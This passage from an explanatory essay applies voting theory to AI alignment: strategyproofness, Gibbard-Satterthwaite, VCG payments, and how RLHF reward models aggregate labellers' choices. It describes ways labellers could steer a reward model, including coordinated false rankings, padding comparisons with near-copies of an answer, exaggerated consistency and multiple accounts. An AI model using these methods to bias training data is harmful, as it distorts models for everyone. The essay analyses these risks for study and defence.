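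Participants who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew theirs, and more often gave fairness as their reason. Differences in attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this. Participants who learned their position only after choosing were also more likely to stand by their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is some evidence that the veil of ignorance brings out more stable preferences. It doesn't test honesty, because the choices affected what people earned in the game, and those who knew their position may have been just as honest in choosing what suited them.

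The company could borrow part of this method. Before deciding which views an assistant would hold on contested questions, or before telling Ana, it could ask her whether the assistant should state them. She could then no longer support V just because she knew it would favour her party. But she would still know her own politics, so if she had a good guess about which way the assistant would lean, she could answer accordingly.

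## Why does combining many people's values invite misreporting?

When the company combines Ana's answer with other people's to choose one default for everyone, she may be able to help her favourite by misreporting her view of another option.

The Borda count, a voting rule, shows how combining people's rankings can reward misreporting. Each voter ranks three options, giving 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. Suppose two users rank the balanced summary (B) first, the stated view (V) second and refusal (R) last, while two others rank them V, B, R. B and V tie at 6 points, and R gets none. If one of V's supporters reports V, R, B instead, B loses a point and V wins by 6 to 5. She doesn't prefer refusal to the balanced summary, but she can safely give R a point because it is so far behind.

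B's supporters can do the same to V. If all four users put R second, each default gets 4 points, and a tie-break could select R, which they all like least. According to An and Du's *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the reward models that developers train to predict which AI outputs people prefer also perform something close to a Borda count.

A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) restates an older principle: in such a mechanism, the other people's reports fix a menu of outcomes for each person, and she always gets the outcome she likes best on her menu. The price lists and lotteries described earlier do this for one person at a time. In the Borda example, the other three ballots leave the fourth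 user a menu with a win for V, a win for B and a tie between them, but her honest ballot gets her the tie, which is not the outcome she likes best. The company could easily fix this for her alone, but it can install only one default, and strategyproofness requires that default to be the best item on everybody's menu at once.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any ordinary voting rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The theorem covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow at least three options to win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, who always gets her first choice among the possible winners, or there is some situation in which a voter gains by misreporting (Gibbard 1973,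 *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*). Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for rules that use scores, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note.

*A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof that assumes the rule is strategyproof and that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. A group is decisive if any option that all its members rank first wins, however everyone else votes. The whole electorate is therefore decisive, and the proof shrinks this group until one person is left.

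The first step is to show that R can't win if every voter ranks either B or V first. Suppose everyone has B and V in the top two places, but R wins. Let B's supporters move V to the top, one at a time. None of them can make R lose this way, because she prefers both B and V to R and would then have gained by lying. So R still wins when everyone ranks V first, which contradicts the assumption that a unanimous favourite wins. A longer version of the argument covers ballots that put R second.

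Now suppose Ana ranks B first and V last, and everyone else ranks V first and B last. The winner must be B or V. If B wins, Ana has beaten everyone else combined. None of the others can unseat B by changing her ballot, because she ranks B last and would gain from the lie. It follows that Ana gets B whenever she ranks it first, and a similar argument extends her power to V and R, so she is a dictator. If V wins instead, the same reasoning shows that everyone except Ana forms a decisive group. The proof then singles out one member of that group, and so on. Each round produces either a dictator or a smaller decisive group. (The later rounds take more work, because people who have left the group still vote.)

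The theorem implies only that somebody could gain by misreporting in some situation, and one lie rarely changes the result among millions of voters. But under the Borda count, V's supporters don't need to know the exact totals. If they think B is the main rival, ranking B last will probably help V, and a campaign could tell all of them to do it.

### Arrow's theorem is about consistency

People often confuse this result with Kenneth Arrow's more famous impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking should too. The collective order of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. There should also be no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's. Arrow proved that no method meets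 all these conditions.

Arrow's difficulty arises even if everyone is honest. Suppose Ana ranks the defaults B, V, R, a second user ranks them V, R, B, and a third ranks them R, B, V. Two of the three prefer B to V, two prefer V to R, and two prefer R to B, so majority voting on each pair produces a cycle rather than a ranking.

The two theorems are still related. In the Borda example, the dishonest user kept her order of B and V but changed the result between them by moving R. Arrow's condition about pairs would rule out any voting method that allows this.

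### Leaving the decision partly to chance

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover voting rules that use chance, and a company could use certain lotteries to remove the incentive to misreport. Under random ballot, the company draws one voter at random and enacts her first choice. A voter who is drawn does best if she has named her real favourite, and the other ballots have no effect. Voters also have no reason to misreport if the company draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

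Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery over rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or can choose between only two fixed options. Gibbard assumed that honesty must be best for any utilities that fit a voter's ranking, and that no voter is indifferent between two options.

Gibbard's proof begins with small changes to a ballot. Suppose Ana ranks B, V, R and considers swapping V and R. If the swap raised B's chance of winning, someone with her ranking who cared almost only about B would gain by it. If it lowered B's chance, someone who cared almost only about B but truly ranked the options B, R, V would gain by reporting B, V, R. So if nobody can gain by misreporting, swapping two neighbouring options can only move probability between them. Gibbard then shows that the amount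 moved is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on Ana's own ballot and one that depends only on how everybody ranks the two options she swapped. These parts correspond to the two kinds of rule in the lottery.

Voting on a random pair can exclude an option that everyone prefers. If everyone's favourite is B, the company still has a one in three chance of drawing V and R. Gibbard proves that if a strategyproof rule never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other, it must be a lottery over dictators. If the rule must also treat all voters equally, it must be random ballot with equal chances, as Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

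Random ballot gives each side a chance of winning proportional to its size. If 95 of 100 users want B and 5 want R, everyone gets refusals one time in 20. The rule also ignores compromises. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, give an example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options, in which each voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the remaining option second. That option can never win, because no voter ranks it first. If each voter values their own favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.9 and everything else at 0, each expects 0.001 from random ballot and would get 0.9 from the compromise.

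Rankings don't show how good the compromise is, but asking for utilities instead is no remedy. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that even if voters report utilities, any strategyproof rule that always chooses a unanimous favourite must be a random ballot, perhaps with unequal chances. Dutta and colleagues gave a simpler proof and corrected one step of it in a 2008 erratum. They also found that other rules become possible if any two options a person ranks differently must differ in utility by some minimum amount, but these rules approach a random ballot as that minimum shrinks towards zero.

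Hylland's theorem doesn't cover rules that don't always choose the option everyone likes best. One example is the responsive lottery of a randomly drawn user, which can install V even when everyone likes B best. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe finding all the strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility as a long-standing open problem.

Some of these rules do better than random ballot. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare rules by the share of the highest possible total utility that each one guarantees, using the 0-to-1 rescaling mentioned earlier. With three options and many voters, random ballot guarantees only about half. One such case is when half the voters like B best, half like R best, and all of them like V almost as much as their favourite. A mixture of random ballot and one of Feige and Tennenholtz's responsive lotteries guarantees more than 66 percent, while no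 strategyproof rule based on rankings alone can guarantee more than about 64 percent. No strategyproof rule of any kind can guarantee 94 percent.

An AI company could draw a user at random for each question and have the assistant answer as that user would want, rather than letting a single draw settle everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model whose answers vary can reproduce the average effect of such draws, at least approximately, if people's utilities are weighted sums of measurable features of the answers. In theory, there is no limit to how far total utility can fall below its maximum, because the mild preferences of a large majority can prevail over the intense ones of a few. The loss was moderate on four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, but some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at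 random.

### Honesty from people with strong favourites

Lederer considers a weaker requirement, that honesty be best for voters with certain utilities rather than for all voters. One rule chooses a default if more than half the voters rank it first. Otherwise, it picks at random, with equal chances, from the defaults that at least one voter ranks first.

Suppose two users want V, two want R, and the fifth is Ana, whose utilities are 1 for B, 0.6 for V and 0 for R. If she votes honestly, no option has a majority, so each default has a one in three chance and her expected utility is 0.53. If she votes for V, it wins a majority and she gets 0.6 for certain, so she lies. If Ben were in her place, with the same utilities except 0.2 for V, he would expect 0.4 from voting honestly and get only 0.2 from voting for V. With three options, the rule is strategyproof for voters like Ben, whose utility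 drops at least as much from their first choice to their second as from their second to their third.

This makes the rule decisive when there is a clear majority, but the company would have to know in advance that its users resemble Ben more than Ana, which is part of what it is trying to find out. Even this weaker requirement rules out many voting rules. Lederer proves that with four or more options, no rule can always elect the option that beats every other in a two-way majority vote and still keep everyone honest, even if each ranking has only one possible set of utilities.

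### Two options, or a single line

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a voter can only hurt herself by voting for the option she likes less. But majority voting ignores how much people care, so 51 people who slightly prefer V can defeat 49 who strongly oppose it. Majority voting is optimal for two options in Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's analysis because they rescale each voter's utilities to 1 for one option and 0 for the other, which treats all voters as caring equally.

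Someone also has to choose the two options. If the company uses a series of two-way votes to choose among three defaults, users can again gain by voting strategically. Suppose the three users whose preferences formed a cycle vote on B against V, and the winner then faces R. If everyone is honest, B beats V and then loses to R, Ana's least favourite. If Ana votes for V in the first round, V wins that round and then beats R. The company can also decide the result by choosing the order of the votes.

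Misreporting is easier to prevent when people vote on separate questions. The company could hold a majority vote on each of a thousand pairs of possible answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this kind of voting is strategyproof if each person's total utility is the sum of her utilities from the individual questions. That condition would fail if, for instance, Ana minded a left-leaning answer about taxes only when the assistant also gave a left-leaning answer about immigration.

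With more than two options, taking the median gives no one a reason to misreport if the options lie on a line and each person likes options less the further they are from her ideal in either direction. Suppose five users say how often the assistant should state its own view, from 0 for never to 10 for always. Ana says 1, and the others say 3, 4, 8 and 10. The median is 4. If Ana exaggerates and says 0, the median stays at 4. She can move it only by naming a number above 4, which would push it away from her ideal. If the company took the average instead, her exaggeration would lower the result from 5.2 to 5.0, closer to her ideal, so she would have a reason to lie.

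The median wouldn't suit everyone choosing among the three defaults, even if they are placed on a line from refusal through the balanced summary to the stated view. Someone could think that an assistant should either speak its mind or keep quiet, and rank the balanced summary last. The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Adding a second dimension, such as how long the answers should be, can restrict the choice of rules further. Dutta and colleagues cite their earlier proof that, if people may trade off two or more dimensions in almost any smooth way, the only strategyproof rules that respect unanimity are again lotteries over dictators.

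### Paying for the effect on others

Payments let a rule take account of how much people care without giving them a reason to misreport. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, each person reports what a change is worth to her in dollars. The change goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report alters the decision pays what that costs everyone else.

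Suppose a proposed change to the default is worth +30 dollars to one user, −20 to a second and −5 to a third. The total is +5, so the change goes ahead. Without the first user's report, the total would have been −25 and the change would have failed. Her report costs the others 25 dollars, so she pays that amount and comes out 5 dollars ahead. The other two pay nothing, because removing either one's report would not have stopped the change.

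None of the three could have done better by lying. The first user would pay 25 dollars for any report above 25, and if she reported less than 25, she would lose a change worth 30 dollars to her. The second could block the change by reporting −26, but she would then have to pay 25 dollars, the change's net value to the other two, to avoid a loss of 20.

In general, each person's payoff is her own true value for the decision, plus the value that the others report for it, minus an amount that her report can't affect. So she wants the company to choose whatever maximizes the sum of her true value and the others' reports, and an honest report makes it do that. The others' reports set the price here, replacing the random draw that Ana couldn't influence in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

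The 25 dollars can't simply go to the two people who lost out. If they shared it in proportion to their reported losses, the second user would receive 20 dollars. But she could report −24, which would raise the first user's payment to 29 dollars and her own share to 24, and the change would still go ahead.

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) proves that if honesty is always best and the decision always maximizes total value, the payments must belong to a class proposed by Theodore Groves. Each person receives what the decision is worth to the others, minus a charge that depends only on the others' reports. Only the charges can vary, and no choice of them makes the payments always add up to zero, so this problem has no general solution under those two conditions.

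An example with two people shows this. Suppose each values a change at either +10 or −10 dollars. For the payments to cancel out, the two people's charges must add up to the total value of the decision, which is 20 dollars if both favour the change and 0 otherwise. Each person's charge depends only on whether the other is for or against, so there are four possible charges, two for each person. The case where both favour the change and the case where both oppose it together use each of these charges once, so the four must add up to 20. The two cases where they disagree also use each charge once, so the same four must add up to 0. The payments therefore can't cancel out in every case.

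Holmstrom (1979) extended the uniqueness result to many narrower ranges of possible preferences, so assuming a little more about people usually doesn't help. The company has to add its own money, destroy the surplus or give it to outsiders. If it kept the surplus, it would have a reason to put the most divisive questions to a vote.

### Collusion, wealth and moral views

The mechanism protects against a single false report, but not against coordinated ones. If the two opponents of the change agree to report −100 each, the total falls to −170 and the change fails. Neither pays anything, because the other's report alone would have blocked the change. One person with two accounts could do the same without an accomplice, which is a serious weakness for an online vote.

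Like a cash prize, the mechanism also makes the rich seem to care more. If the first user is rich and the other two are poor, her 30 dollars may represent a smaller benefit than the 25 dollars of harm to them. The company can't easily correct for this by favouring the worst-off. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen cite a theorem by Kevin Roberts which says, with some qualifications, that even with payments the only goal an honest mechanism can fully achieve for unrestricted preferences is to maximize a weighted sum of people's values. The company could give poorer users more weight, but only if it learned who they were from something other than their reports. (Quadratic voting sets a simpler price, under which v votes cost v squared.)

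Moral views fit this scheme worst. Suppose Ana thinks it wrong for a company to nudge voters, and that no sum of money would make it right. The company needs a number, so she writes −1,000,000. If the nudging is worth a net 25 dollars to everyone else, she blocks it and pays 25 dollars. But if an equally committed person on the other side writes +2,000,000, the nudging goes ahead and that person pays about a million dollars. The result then depends on who picked the larger number and was willing to risk the bill.

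An impartial judgement causes a further problem because it may already take everyone's interests into account. If Ana reports −40 after weighing the change's effects on other users, the company counts their interests twice when it adds their reports to hers. She could report only how the change would affect her personally, but then the company would have no record of her moral view.

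## How exposed is AI training on human feedback to strategic answers?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers combine the judgements of thousands of people, called labellers or annotators. The labellers compare an AI model's answers, and the developer uses their choices to train the model. A labeller who wants the model to favour her party could try to steer it by choosing answers she doesn't prefer. Whether she succeeds depends on how the training uses her choices.

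### From clicks to scores

The developer uses a language model to generate two answers to the same question, and a labeller picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score.

The scores usually come from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores r(y) and r(y′), the chance that a labeller prefers y is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The same formula described Ana's random mistakes earlier. Equal scores give each answer a 50 percent chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95 percent.

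Training then adjusts the scores to fit the labeller's choices. Each comparison adds a penalty (the loss) of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. If the reward model scores one answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller picks the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when she picks the lower-scored one.

This penalty is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so RLHF already contains a proper scoring rule. However, the rule scores the reward model's forecasts against the labeller's clicks. Training pushes those forecasts towards how often people click each option, but it gives the labeller no reason to click honestly.

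Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose two answers start equally likely and their scores differ by 0.42. The higher-scoring one becomes 1.5 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and 67 times if β is 10. A labeller who shifts the scores slightly may therefore change the model's behaviour a great deal.

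### Why the scores rank answers by Borda count

Training on human feedback has to combine labellers' conflicting preferences into a single set of scores. In an idealised case, these scores rank answers by Borda count, the voting rule that V's supporters exploited in the last section. An answer's Borda score here is the chance that a random labeller prefers it to another answer chosen at random.

The proof looks at the point where the loss is smallest. There, a tiny change in any one answer's score must leave the loss unchanged. For answer y, calculus turns this condition into an equation:

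average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of the share who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side is a strictly increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every answer if we count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher r. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

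Suppose 100 labellers compare the three defaults: the balanced summary (B), the stated view (V) and refusal (R). Of the labellers, 52 rank them V > B > R, 43 rank them B > R > V, and 5 rank them R > V > B.

| Default | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to V | Prefer it to R | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | – | 43% | 95% | 69% | 1.24 |
| V | 57% | – | 52% | 54.5% | 0.82 |
| R | 5% | 48% | – | 26.5% | 0 |

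B gets the highest reward, although majorities prefer V to each of the other two defaults. The fitted scores imply that 60 percent of labellers would choose B over V. This contradicts the majority preference because no three scores can match all three percentages.

V's supporters can change this result without lying about V. If 30 of the 52 claim to prefer refusal to the balanced summary (B), B's Borda score falls to 54 percent and V moves into first place. No labeller could do this without others who agreed to tell the same lie.

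People who influence which answers the labellers see can also favour an answer by adding near-copies of it. If the developer collects comparisons of six near-identical versions of V along with B and R, each version of V scores 51 percent and B scores 50 percent, even if every labeller is honest. B gains less from beating R because R is a smaller part of the competition. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide what counts as close.

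The Borda result assumes that the developer knows the exact share of labellers on each side of every comparison, that every answer can have any score, and that a best-fitting set of finite scores exists. In practice, developers see only a small sample of comparisons, and many replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the ideal case, training on majority choices gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. V would then come first in the example even if no labeller lied.

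Real reward models also score all answers with one shared set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. In some cases, a model ranks an answer that every labeller prefers below the alternative, because its parameters fit most of the comparisons but not that one. Sharing parameters makes it harder for a dishonest labeller to predict how her choice will affect the model, but it doesn't protect honest labellers.

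### One labeller against the rest

Some newer training methods estimate each labeller's preferences separately before combining them. This can protect minorities whose views disappear in a pooled average, but it can also make exaggeration more effective. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a labeller's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as its length or tone. Each labeller has her own weights and cares about how the finished model behaves.

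In their simplest example, one labeller, Ana, cares only about balance, and the other, Ben, cares only about brevity. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on balance and 0 on brevity. If both labellers are honest, the first answer has a total value of 1 and the second 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total picks the first. If Ana chooses as though she hated brevity as much as she loves balance, the first answer appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 0.5 and the second answer wins, which raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against a method designed to protect the worst-off labeller.

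A labeller can do more damage by claiming to care about something nobody cares about. Suppose 100 labellers each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and another labeller cares only about a slogan. The first answer scores 0.99 on accuracy. The second scores 0 on accuracy, 0.01 on the slogan and 1 on bullet points, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the first answer wins by 99 to 0.01. If the slogan's supporter acts as though she puts a weight of 100 on bullet points, the second answer wins by 100 to 99, and she gains 0.01 while the others lose 99 in total.

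This worst case needs generous assumptions. The method must let one labeller's apparent weight equal everyone else's combined, and the bad answer must contain an unusually large amount of the irrelevant feature. A developer could limit how much weight any one person has, but that wouldn't stop Ana's lie about brevity, which involves no large claims.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on what any strategyproof method can achieve. They turn an election into a training problem with one question and one possible answer for each candidate. Each labeller's reward is 1 for her favourite, just under 1 for her second choice and almost 0 for every other answer. Any strategyproof training method for this problem would also be a strategyproof way to run the election, so by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem it would have to either follow a single labeller's preferences or choose between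 only two answers.

Suppose the method always picks Ana's favourite answer, and the other 99 labellers rank that answer last and share a favourite that she ranks second. Ana's favourite has a total value of about 1, when the method could have picked an answer worth almost 100. If a method can choose between only two answers, both may be worth almost nothing to anyone. With k labellers, a strategyproof method may therefore achieve only 1/k of the best possible total.

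The paper extends this bound to methods that use chance, but that step looks less secure. The extension relies on Gibbard's theorem about lotteries, which requires honesty to be best for every set of utilities that fits a ranking, but the paper's construction gives each ranking only one set. Rules that respond to utilities, such as the responsive lotteries, can fall outside the theorem. The bound also describes the worst case, in which labellers disagree more completely than they usually do.

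### A median for each feature

To get around the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently, so that, for example, making answers more balanced never requires making them longer. Under this assumption, they propose a method called the pessimistic median.

The method first estimates each labeller's weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across labellers. Since the true weights could lie anywhere within the margins of error, there is a range of possible medians. The method chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case result across that range.

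If the weights were known exactly, honesty would always be best, for the same reason as in the last section's median vote. The method would turn a feature up as far as possible when its median weight is positive and down as far as possible when it is negative.

In practice the developer has to infer the weights from noisy choices. Even if a labeller answers sincerely, the developer may estimate one of her weights with the wrong sign, so she might exaggerate to prevent that. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that she can expect to gain little this way if she makes enough comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the upper bound on her expected gain. The bound also requires that her comparisons reveal her weight on every feature the finished model might display, since a lie could push the model in any direction.

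The paper's guarantee about the quality of the result is weaker. Part of its bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of labellers and shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. If the developer doubled the number of labellers, each would have to make four times as many comparisons to keep that part of the bound the same.

The paper concludes that with enough labellers and data, the method approaches the best possible total. This assumes that the median approaches the average as more labellers join, which isn't guaranteed. If 60 percent of labellers put a weight of 1 on stating a view and 40 percent put a weight of −5 on it, the median is 1 and the average is −1.4, however many labellers there are. The method would then state the view, even though doing so does more harm than good by the paper's own measure.

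The assumption that features are independent is also strong. A model can't always be both brief and thorough, for example, and if two features are linked, a labeller may be able to gain on one by lying about the other.

### Pooled training and the temptation to exaggerate

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's clicks and doesn't estimate individual weights, so the story about bullet points can't happen there in that form. Each click counts once. If 1,000 labellers each supply an equal share of the comparisons on a question, no labeller can change the recorded split by more than 0.1 percentage points.

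Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse pooled training using a model's impact on each feature, meaning how much more of that feature the model's choices provide than coin flips would. Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between two answers that differ by 1 unit of balance, and picks the more balanced one 80 percent of the time. A coin would pick it 50 percent of the time, so the model's impact on balance is 0.3. If Ana's weight on balance is 2, the model is worth 0.6 more to her than a coin. With several features, her benefit is the sum, across features, of the model's impact on the feature times her weight on it.

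A model's possible impacts form a solid shape with flat sides, called the impact space. A developer who knew everyone's weights could maximize total benefit by choosing the point in this space that lies farthest in the direction of the average weights. A strategyproof method, such as a separate vote on each question, gives each person a menu of points in the space, and her own report can't enlarge that menu.

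Pooled RLHF is close to random ballot, a voting method in which nobody can gain by lying. If the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, it has the same average impact as a procedure that draws a labeller at random for each question and follows her click. This procedure is a version of random ballot when every labeller always clicks on the answer she prefers.

The Bradley-Terry model, however, assumes that labellers sometimes choose the answer they like less. Suppose Ana prefers one answer by a margin of 1, so she would choose it 73 percent of the time if she answered honestly. If she acts as though the margin were 3, she chooses it 95 percent of the time and almost doubles her influence on the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the labeller. But here exaggerating means choosing her favourite more consistently, which few people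 would call a lie. If she had been choosing the other answer out of carelessness, the developer should even welcome the change. But the developer can no longer tell how much she cares, because a labeller who wants influence will choose her favourite just as consistently whether her preference is slight or strong.

This result differs from the Borda example, in which V's supporters gained by ranking B last, because the developer uses the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model chooses between pairs of options with the fitted probabilities. If V's supporters pretend to prefer R to B, they gain when the model chooses between V and B, but they lose more when R is one of the options. If the developer instead pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answer, R never appears and the lie does them no harm. Developers train models to produce high-scoring answers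 from everything they could say, so the Borda example is probably closer to practice, especially when β is large.

### What random ballot costs on real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much benefit random ballot would lose in the four sets of choices from the last section. In each set, people chose repeatedly between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney or two groups that a runaway vehicle might hit. The researchers inferred each person's weights from these choices, then compared random ballot with the best result a developer could achieve knowing all the weights.

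| Subject of the choices | Benefit lost under random ballot | Average lead of the majority over the minority | Choices the estimated weights predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss rises as people become more evenly divided, because random ballot then gives the losing side more of the decisions. For the language-model answers, which came from 2,387 people, random ballot would lose about a quarter of the possible benefit. The figure for food donations comes from only 19 people. The trolley figure is the least reliable, since the estimated weights predict people's choices only slightly better than chance.

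These calculations also follow the Bradley-Terry model in treating consistent answers as evidence of strong views. A careful person with mild views may therefore count for more than a careless person with strong ones. "Benefit" is also an odd word for some of these choices, because a person who thinks younger patients should get kidneys first is making a moral judgement and may gain nothing when the AI model follows it.

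The table measures the loss from protecting against lying but not the damage lying would do without that protection, so a developer can't use it to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. Pursuing other goals can also give labellers a reason to lie again. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total benefit while guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under coin flips. The calculation gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below that minimum, so a labeller could gain by appearing to be one of them.

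### Who would bother to lie?

These results show what a labeller could gain, but not whether labellers try to gain it. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that some might misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour, but they present this as a possibility, not a documented case.

A paid labeller has little to gain from such a campaign. A false answer takes no longer than an honest one, but if she is one of a thousand labellers, its effect is tiny, and she may never use the finished model. She has much more reason to care about her pay, which could make her hurry, and she may also care about keeping the job. When OpenAI recruited labellers for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, its researchers tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Under a test like that, it makes sense to guess what the researchers would say,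 which is also a strategic answer. Paid labellers probably have more reason to answer strategically in this way than for political ends.

A paid labeller could have more influence if she can choose her tasks. Someone who handles a tenth of the comparisons about immigration has a hundred times as much influence on that subject as someone who handles a thousandth. Developers can prevent this by assigning comparisons at random.

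Volunteers have more reason to answer strategically, because an open invitation to shape an AI model's politics will attract people who care about them. They can recruit friends, agree on a tactic and open several accounts. Open collection also attracts automated answers. The trolley problems came from Moral Machine, a public website with millions of participants, and Wojtowicz and colleagues screened out bots before using the data. A bot isn't necessarily meant to change a result, but a developer who can't screen out bots also can't stop a campaign from using them.

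Neither random ballot nor the median would help much against such a campaign. They make it pointless for one person to give one false answer, but they still give a person with fifty accounts fifty times her proper weight. For open public input, checking who takes part is probably more urgent than finding a strategyproof way to combine the answers. A developer could invite a random sample of the public instead of accepting whoever turns up.

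Many developers now also use an AI model to compare answers according to written principles. Human labellers can't distort those comparisons, but people who want to sway the results can try to influence which principles are chosen.

### When is a strategic answer a fault?

We can call a labeller's answer dishonest only if we know what the developer asked her for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can have: extension, evidence and authority.

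Under extension, labellers apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". If Ana has this job, she should click on the answer the company would choose. She is at fault if she clicks to help her party, or if she sincerely follows her own taste against the company's policy. The company can check her answers against its own and overrule her whenever it disagrees.

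Labellers who provide evidence act as witnesses, either to a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or to what their community thinks. Coyne sees this role in Anthropic's early work on RLHF, which let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Any strategic answer from a witness is false testimony, even if it serves a good cause. Developers have to be careful how they look for false testimony, because disagreement about a fact means some labellers are wrong, but labellers who disagree about what is offensive may all be reporting accurately. Removing the outliers in that case will give the developer a false picture of the community.

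On the authority view, the labellers' choices count because of who the labellers are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that represents the public and whose decisions give the company a reason to act even when it disagrees. Legislators often vote for a second choice to keep out something worse, and few people call that lying. If the company has handed a decision to a panel, Ana's strategic click is a vote rather than a report, so it can't be false. It may still lead to a result that most of the panel dislikes, but then the company should fix the voting rule instead of looking for insincere members.

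On Coyne's account, labellers have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. Packing the panel with volunteers from one party would therefore be a serious fault. A thousand such volunteers would have no authority, even if they all answered sincerely.

Developers often leave labellers' role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Under these instructions, Ana might vote for the policy she wants while Ben guesses what the company wants, and nobody could tell from their clicks who was being strategic. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions and choosing a role for each. For answers about the minimum wage, the company could ask economists whether a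 summary gets the evidence right, and ask a representative panel whether the assistant should state a view.

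## Does quadratic voting bring out how much people care?

Clicking takes a labeller the same effort whether her preference is slight or strong. Quadratic voting instead charges more for each additional vote. A voter can buy as many votes as she likes on a question, including fractions of a vote, but v votes cost v² dollars in total, so one vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The option with more votes wins. The economist Glen Weyl proposed this rule in 2012 for decisions between two options. Others had suggested squared prices decades earlier for choosing how much of a public good to provide.

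### Why the price is squared

Suppose the company holds such a vote between the balanced summary (B) and the stated view (V). Getting B instead of V is worth W dollars to Ana, and she thinks each extra vote has a chance p of changing the result, so one more vote is worth p × W dollars to her. If she has already bought v votes, the next one costs about 2v dollars. She should stop buying when the next vote costs as much as it is worth to her, at v = pW/2. If everyone has the same p, a person who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes, and the option worth more in total wins.

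Ana's expected gain from v votes is pWv − v², which equals (pW/2)² − (v − pW/2)². Her choice affects only the last term, as in the quadratic score for rain, so she does best with pW/2 votes. But that number depends on p, her own guess about how close the vote will be, as well as on W. Quadratic voting therefore isn't strategyproof, because her best number of votes depends on what other people do. The company also can't tell from her votes whether she cares a lot or just expects a close result.

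Other rising prices give the wrong answer in some cases, though they look just as reasonable. Suppose one user would pay 30 dollars to have V, two others want B, and all three put p at 0.1. The table shows how many votes each side buys under three prices.

| Price of v votes | V (worth 30) against B (worth 20 + 20) | V (worth 30) against B (worth 20 + 5) |
|---|---|---|
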